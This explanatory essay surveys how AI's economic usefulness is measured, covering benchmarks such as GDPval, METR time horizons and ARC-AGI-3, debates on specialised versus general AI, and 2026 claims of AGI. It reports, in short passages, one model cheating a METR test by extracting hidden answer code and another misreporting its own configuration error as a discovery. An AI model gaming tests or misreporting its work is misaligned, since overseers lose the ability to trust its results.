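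Now suppose the AI starts with 50% reliability at all ten steps, and its developer raises them to 99% one at a time.

| Steps at 99% | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 9 | 46% |
| 10 | 90% |

The first improvement adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about 45 points, almost as much as the other nine together, so the last missing ability can be worth more than the earlier ones. A developer might ignore that ability while the AI is bad at everything, then spend heavily on it once the AI can do the rest. But the ability is worth less if people can easily do that part of the job themselves. If a person will do the last step for $5, no employer will pay more than about $5 extra per job for an AI that can do it.

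The model is too strict for many jobs. A report with an ugly chart may still be worth reading, and workers can often repeat a step that failed. A step that works half the time will succeed at least once in four tries about 94% of the time, though retrying only helps if someone can tell when the step has worked.

### Dividing a job between people and machines

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb add a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks and does each with 90% reliability if she spends an hour on it, or 95% if she spends two. Alone, she completes the job 35% of the time. A machine then takes over five of the tasks with 88% reliability, which gives her two hours for each of the other five. The success rate rises to 41%, even though the machine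 is slightly worse than she was at every task it does.

Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise when machines automate only part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They also criticise the indices that economists use to estimate each job's exposure to AI. These indices typically add up the risk to each task separately, which overstates how many workers AI will displace if the tasks depend on one another.

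Handing work back and forth between AI and people also takes time. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose AI is better at steps 1 and 3 but a person is better at step 2, where the AI's extra mistakes set the company back by the equivalent of ten minutes. If stopping the AI to brief the person and check the work takes 20 minutes, the company should let the AI run all three steps. A company may therefore give AI work that people do better. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that in existing automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

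How useful an AI is depends less on how many human abilities it lacks than on where in the job those abilities are needed. A task at the end, such as signing off a finished report, is easier to leave to a person than one that recurs every few minutes.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI does professional tasks. A team at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to turn their work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the first results, from October 2025, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

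A model can save time even if it loses most of these comparisons. Suppose an expert tries the model once, checks its work and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to check a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a 39% win rate against experts. If the expert redoes the task whenever the model loses, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time and made the work slower, because checking its output took more time than using it saved. With these averages, a model starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%, far below parity with experts.

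The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The average task took $361 of expert time, and GPT-5 saved about $55 of that. If one task in a hundred led to an undetected mistake that cost $10,000, the expected loss of $100 per task would exceed the saving.

GDPval also gives the model unusually clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. The test excludes work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge nobody has written down.

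Later models do much better on GDPval tasks, but many of the newer scores only compare models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an Elo rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on one version of GDPval, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means that Opus 5 should win about 64% of comparisons with Fable 5, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5 would beat a professional.

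### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole projects instead of separate tasks. The 240 projects were jobs that freelancers had already completed for money, or comparable work, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

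When Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of its projects. GPT-5 scores 1.7% on the RLI leaderboard, although it won 39% of its comparisons in GDPval. The two tests cover different kinds of work, and the RLI includes a lot of design, at which models were weak. The O-ring model suggests another reason for the gap, which is that a freelance project often has several parts, and a client may reject all of it if one is faulty, such as a video that ends halfway through or a house that changes shape between two drawings. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete.

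Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the improvement came from the Center giving the models professional software, larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their work. But developers have released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can now do.

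Even Fable 5's 15.8% success rate would be commercially useful if clients could easily identify the successes. But Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. Identifying the acceptable projects also takes skill. An automated judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to notice.

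Newer tests also show a gap between doing most of a job and finishing it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but has a pass rate of only 45.9%.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. To do this, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from how long each task takes a person. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the AI itself can work.

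When GPT-5 came out, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. As a rough extrapolation, if the same curve held at higher reliability, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. An AI that is impressive at 50% reliability may still be too unreliable for a job in which ten steps must all succeed.

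Users may get better results than these averages suggest. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes can give it those and assign the rest to people.

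*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. As Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR now warns that these tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

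An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a day. METR compares AI with a new employee, not someone who has known the company's systems for years. Its tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They can finish some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled musician, is too hard for current models.

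In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models kept improving at work that a computer could check. But when asked to design a new test of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

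### How much of this reaches output?

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested AI on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, including coding, graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for some models to finish their answers, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models.

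But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and partly automated it. A small improvement in quality can make AI much more useful if it means nobody has to redo the work. Below that level, AI may still provide a helpful draft, but a person has to find and fix its mistakes.

AI can increase activity more than it increases finished work. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Testing, design and decisions about what to release may not have sped up as much as writing code. In July, He and colleagues reported that merged code changes at one firm had about doubled. Merged changes are closer to finished work than coding activity is, but the most productive engineers may adopt new tools first, which would exaggerate AI's measured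 effect.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that tests such as METR's overstate what AI can do at work, and compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This may be partly because staff gave AI easy work without testing it on harder work. But for a business that wants to know what AI will do for it this year, such data are probably more useful than scores on well-defined tests.

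AI can also succeed at a task and still cost too much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. On a public project to train a small language model faster, the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models METR tested. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so even the best models were competitive only for small improvements.

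### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. He describes production as a chain of tasks in which people's work becomes the weak link as machines improve. Computers can invert a matrix (a standard mathematical operation) extremely fast, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links.

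Suppose software accounts for 2% of an economy's costs, and more software can't easily make up for a shortage of anything else. If software became free and unlimited, the other 98% of costs, for things such as houses and haircuts, would remain. Despite this extraordinary progress in software, the economy could produce at most 1/0.98 times as much, or about 2% more. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy instead of a research project.

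How much partial automation raises output depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose ten people each do one of ten equally necessary tasks, and AI automates eight. If the eight people stay idle, output doesn't rise, because the remaining two tasks still have one worker each. If they all learn the remaining tasks, each task has five workers and output can rise fivefold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats both extremes and finds that the remaining tasks limit output less when workers move to them quickly. A translator can't become a surgeon in a month, so the real effect is likely to fall somewhere in between.

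Estimates of future growth vary widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, and that automation has helped mainly by moving more tasks to the faster-improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's work sensible but expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones assumes.

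The weak-link arithmetic is sound, but we can't use it to predict how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. For physical work, the main obstacle is cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI could speed up the fall in prices by helping to design robots, so the share may reach 10% sooner.

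Weak links limit AI's economic benefits more than its potential for harm. Jones points out that someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software but useless at everything else adds little to the economy, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system.

### How quickly can businesses adopt it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, however capable it becomes. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before they can use AI widely, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy. On this view, even an AI that met a common definition of AGI would not cause a sudden economic shock.

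Machines could connect telephone calls, for example, long before AT&T, then the largest American telephone company, could do without its operators. Inventors developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the fact that almost every other activity in the business depended on how operators handled calls.

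People who expect faster adoption can point to recent sales and use. Microsoft's quarterly revenue from OpenAI has risen well above last year's average. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Unlike a telephone exchange, a language model needs no new equipment in the customer's office, so an employee can start using one the same day.

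The same survey also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Buying AI is much quicker than reorganising a company around it. Some gains may also go to customers through lower prices or to staff who finish early, and neither would increase profits. The historical comparison is most convincing for work in which many departments or outside regulators have to change together, and weaker for programming, where one person can adopt a tool alone.

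### Work that pays without human parity

How often an AI must succeed to be useful depends mainly on how long its output takes to check. If someone needs four hours to do a job and fifteen minutes to check an AI's attempt, the AI saves time once it succeeds more than about 6% of the time. If checking takes three hours, it must succeed more than 75% of the time. This helps explain why AI became useful for programming while it still made many mistakes, since tests can catch a lot of them in seconds. A cheap legal opinion from an AI may be worth very little if a lawyer has to repeat all the research to check it.

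AI that lacks some human abilities is most useful where its work is easy to check and its mistakes can be reversed, especially if one person can handle the difficult parts of many jobs. A company that gets thousands of customer enquiries, most of them routine, can let AI answer those and send the unusual ones to a small team.

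## Could many specialised systems reach general ability together?

A company could pass unusual enquiries to other AI systems that handle them better, instead of passing them to people. A network of enough such systems might do nearly everything people can do, although no single system in it could. AI could then reach human breadth, and perhaps go beyond it, without anyone building a human-level machine.

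### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019) develops this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects AI to develop as a growing set of services, such as translating, driving and designing spacecraft. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Eventually the set would cover almost every task at a superhuman level, which Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services.

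One service in the set would develop new services. Drexler considers this equivalent to general intelligence, which he understands as an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities. A person who learns to program adds that skill to the ones they already have, whereas a computer system can build a separate program that has the new skill and remain unchanged itself.

He contrasts this with what he calls an AGI agent, a single system that contains all the abilities, improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He thinks such agents are possible, but he sees them as one of many products of advanced AI, not as the way to develop it.

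A service can know a great deal and still do only one thing. A superb translation service would need to know some chemistry, history and psychology, because texts can cover any of them, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), compares services to the machines that replaced human muscle. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately.

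Services could also work without the lifelong learning that language models lack. Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. Developers can train a new version of the driving software on the combined experience of thousands of self-driving cars and install it in every car.

### The development loop

Suppose a hospital wants a service that schedules its operating theatres. In Drexler's model, AI services would handle the request roughly like this:

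1. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, such as whether emergencies may displace planned operations.
2. Another proposes designs, using a stock of existing components and training methods.
3. Others build the scheduler and train it on suitable data, with a measure of success chosen for this task.
4. Independent services test it and look for faults.
5. Once the hospital is using it, monitoring services collect feedback for the next version.

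Meanwhile, research services look for better algorithms and training methods and add them to the stock. The services that build other services also come from this stock, so an improvement can speed up the next round of improvements. This is recursive improvement, but no system has to redesign itself. Drexler compares it to today's research community, in which many loosely connected groups advance the field together.

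People would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but he argued that this dependence would shrink because advances in AI would make it possible to automate all human tasks, including those in AI research.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that AI can eventually do every human task. The argument also leaves open how broad each service must be. If choosing and judging research takes broad ability, as the agents' rejected NeurIPS papers suggest, at least one service will have to be fairly general.

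### Would a general agent work better?

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that weak services are hard to combine "in a way that's competitive with unified agents", while powerful ones are hard to make safe. For example, a company might design a chemical plant with separate services for chemistry, engineering and finance. A slightly less pure product might allow a much cheaper reactor, but the chemistry service would optimise for purity and the finance service would receive only the price of the chosen reactor. A single agent that understood all three subjects would be more likely to spot the saving.

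Drexler replies that most knowledge comes in clusters with few links between them. Chemists and financial managers learn their subjects separately, and whoever coordinates them needs only part of what each knows. A single system that did both jobs would need similar internal divisions, which would be harder to inspect. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he treats specialisation inside a model as evidence for his view, citing a 2017 translation model whose sub-networks specialised during training. But engineers trained that model as a whole, so the example also supports his critics' case.

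*Book Review* raises the separate problem that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People approach them with common sense, which probably comes from understanding thousands of subjects, from gardening to ballistics. Drexler accepts that some services will need to reason across many fields, but sees no reason why they should be agents. This is a reasonable answer to worries about machines with their own goals, but it concedes more about breadth, because a service that can reason about any subject is already fairly general.

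Alexander also expects pressure to build general agents if they turn out to be more effective. Drexler thinks they would add little, because customers would already have services that do the same jobs. He still expects people to build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because many dream of achieving AGI and advanced services would make it easier.

Convenience might also be a commercial reason to build a general agent. A customer who has to coordinate twenty services may pay for one system to do it. That system might be little more than a planning service connected to the others. In that case, the general agent would come after superhuman services, so it would not be a prerequisite for them.

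### A few general models, many services

In 2019 Drexler wrote that for AI systems "generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across all human knowledge. Companies then trained language models that generalise across much of it. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a report, write a program and answer a medical question.

He revisited his forecast after GPT-4's release. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be more complex to build. They also suggested that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. But he maintained that his overall picture still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks through further training or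 instructions, and general ability had made this specialisation easier.

Drexler was largely right about how people would use AI. Most customers buy help with particular tasks, and companies are automating their own research piece by piece while people set the priorities. Even most of the products companies now call agents carry out tasks their users choose, so he would count them as services.

He expected breadth to come from combining many narrow components, but much of it appeared inside each component. AI's history since 2019 therefore supports his claim that useful services can come before AGI agents, but not the stronger claim that general ability will come from combining specialised systems.

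### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues made a newer version of the stronger claim in December 2025. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of AI agents that has general ability even though no single agent does. Drexler relied on a development service to create missing abilities, whereas agents in a patchwork mostly find and use abilities that other agents already have, aided by shared communication standards. A general system could therefore come about without anyone planning it.

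Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code to analyse trends in the figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Whether a group of specialists beats a single general agent depends on how good the specialists are and how much goes wrong between them. Suppose a report takes four steps and a general agent does each correctly 80% of the time. It gets the whole report right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Four specialists that are each 95% reliable would succeed about 81% of the time. But if each of the four handovers also has a 5% chance of losing something important, their success rate falls to about 66% (0.95⁸). A general agent could match that by getting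 each step right about 90% of the time.

#### Would customers choose specialists?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general models are too expensive for most tasks. Demand for cheaper models that are good enough would therefore produce many specialised ones, and developers would put more effort into systems that send each task to the right model.

Suppose a company has 1,000 requests, and a specialist system costs 2 cents per request while a general model costs 20. Sending everything to the general model costs $200. If the specialist can handle 900 of the requests and the general model handles the rest, the total is $38, plus the cost of sorting the requests. But if the general model's price falls to 4 cents, using it for everything costs $40 and using both costs $22. The $18 saving may not cover the cost of sorting requests and maintaining a second system.

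Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper, but they give no price data. Developers also sell small general models, so a cheap model need not be specialised. Demand for cheap, adequate AI is therefore a good reason to expect many different models in use, but a weaker reason to expect most of them to be specialised.

If connecting agents stays expensive, companies will connect few of them and the network will lack many abilities. The network could grow quickly if shared standards make connections very cheap. A better coordinator could also produce a sudden improvement by finding combinations of existing agents that nobody had tried.

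#### When would a patchwork become AGI?

A laboratory can test a single model before release and compare its ability profile with people's. This is harder to do with a network, which has no release date and whose members change all the time. The agents needed for a task may all exist without being connected, or they may stop working together because one company has raised its prices.

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities to count as general. They would track the most complex tasks the best groups of agents can do, and watch for stable groups that exchange a lot of information. They accept that the change may be continuous, with no particular day on which AGI arrives. The choice of tasks would still affect the result, as it does when testing a single model.

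The network may also include people. If agents set the objectives and hire a person only to repair a machine or give an expert opinion, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They limit the human role because almost any group becomes generally intelligent if a person does enough of the work.

### Teams against single agents

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, and a fair test has to account for that. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and test. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. The agents in a team either worked independently, debated with one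 another, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator.

The table gives average success rates for single agents and for the best kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
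| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to go through all this material in sequence, and often runs out of steps before it has covered enough of it.

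The Minecraft tasks are different because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked which materials were available and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between them used up capacity that the agents needed for reasoning. Agents working independently did even worse than the best team, succeeding 17% of the time.

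Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but the best teams outperformed single agents at business activities, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on new combinations, and the software results come from 20 problems. Token use was also imperfectly matched. Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to perform as well as a single agent, so the comparison may overstate how well teams perform.

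Other experiments limited the amount of reasoning directly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) used questions that require several linked facts, such as who was prime minister when a certain novelist was born. With the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team, unless the single agents had trouble using the information in their context. Many of the gains earlier researchers reported for teams may therefore have come from extra computing.

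Teams can, however, make good use of more computing when a job divides well. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs and prove that the programs work. When the agents split the job into smaller goals, giving more computing to one team was better than starting a separate one, up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

With the same total computing, neither a single strong agent nor a team of weaker ones is always more accurate. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and 80% of the time with three times as much computing. Three weaker agents that make independent mistakes and take a majority vote are right about 78% of the time, so the single strong agent is slightly better. If the extra computing had raised its accuracy only to 75%, the team would be more accurate. *Phase Transition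 for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies this choice mathematically, including how quickly a single agent improves with more computing.

### Networks built on one general model

The voting example assumes that the three agents make independent mistakes. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and if they always do, a majority vote is right only 70% of the time. Many networks have this weakness to some degree. Kim and colleagues ran each team in their experiments on a single model. Tomašev and colleagues expect some networks to consist of copies of one model, and regard this as an advantage because copies may be less likely to work against each other.

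Such a network can read more documents than fit in one copy's context window, and it can finish sooner than one copy because the copies work in parallel. The large gain in financial analysis came from teams of this kind. This supports one part of the patchwork hypothesis, that a group can be more capable than its members.

But the financial report example counts against the idea that general ability comes from combining narrow systems, because each agent is a copy of a model that is already broad. The agents differ mainly in their tools and instructions. Many current models can search, read documents and run code, so one agent with all the tools could probably attempt the whole report. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a single agent choosing from a library of skills can perform about as well as a team, faster and with far fewer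 tokens. The single agent began to fail when it had too many easily confused skills, and sorting them into a hierarchy helped.

Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. A thousand copies of the Go program KataGo would be no better than one at recognising a dangerous ring of stones. Dividing work among copies can overcome limits of time and context, but it cannot add an ability the model lacks.

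Networks that combine different kinds of system are better evidence for a patchwork. A language model can use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, use Lean to check a proof and hire a person to run a laboratory test. AlphaFold could not write the research plan, however many copies were running, and the language model might predict the protein's shape badly without AlphaFold. The specialists here add abilities that the general model lacks, but the general model still supplies most of the network's breadth.

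## Is human-level AI a late milestone, and has it been reached?

General models with good tools can now do so many kinds of work that some prominent people say AGI has arrived. If they are right, AI reached human level fairly early, while it still had large gaps in its abilities. But if AGI requires filling those gaps, it will come late, after machines have surpassed people at many other things.

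### The claims of arrival

As early as 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had achieved generality, the key property of AGI. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He separates generality from level of intelligence, so his definition of AGI requires breadth but hardly any skill, and it includes even the first large language models, which were barely articulate.

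Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, set a higher standard. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge one another, by conversation and problem-solving, without expecting any single test to be decisive. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

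- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, passed for human in 73% of conversations in one such test, more often than the real people did.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

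Chen and colleagues say that leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and that AGI does not require the third because hardly anyone meets it.

They also argue that a machine's gaps should count no more than a person's. Stephen Hawking could barely move, but nobody thought him less intelligent for it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story replies that if AGI means doing what people can do, that includes controlling a body. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough table of stored answers could give all the right replies without being intelligent, so it matters how a machine produces its answers. His objection matters for whether machines think, but less for what they can do, since a correct answer is equally useful to an employer either way.

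*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Every healthy adult has general intelligence, but no adult can do almost all the cognitive work that people do, as a strict definition of AGI requires. A machine could likewise have general intelligence without meeting that definition.

The three tiers are also ordered by how difficult people find the tasks. A system can progress from conversation to olympiad mathematics without showing that it can run a small office for a month.

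Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has moved closer to declaring AGI during 2026. R&D World (2026) reports that earlier in the year he said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to remain jagged but handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that OpenAI once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, but that no such moment came. He thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people's AGI threshold".

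Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived and credited Astra, but he did not define AGI. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI, by which he meant an agent that could create a company worth a billion dollars, even briefly. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September announcement did not mention the billion-dollar test. An analyst told her that Astra's ability to pass it would remain hypothetical until someone built such a business with an AI model.

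### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

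Astra's score depends on its *harness*, the software that controls which tools a model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it manages long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

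| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This suggests Astra mainly lacked a good way to keep what it had worked out when it used the standard harness. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

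The standard harness gives the fair comparison between models. On it, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on the other harness. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what customers can get, because any developer can use the same features. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not.

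Astra also learned the games quickly. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after AI could solve the games.

Astra reached human level on these games in how efficiently it used actions, but it cost much more than paying people would have. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

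ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Other tests, and the sceptics

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model against tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

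The evidence in this comparison is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's test, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra has no direct results for some other proposed abilities, and it could not take Wozniak's coffee test without a robot.

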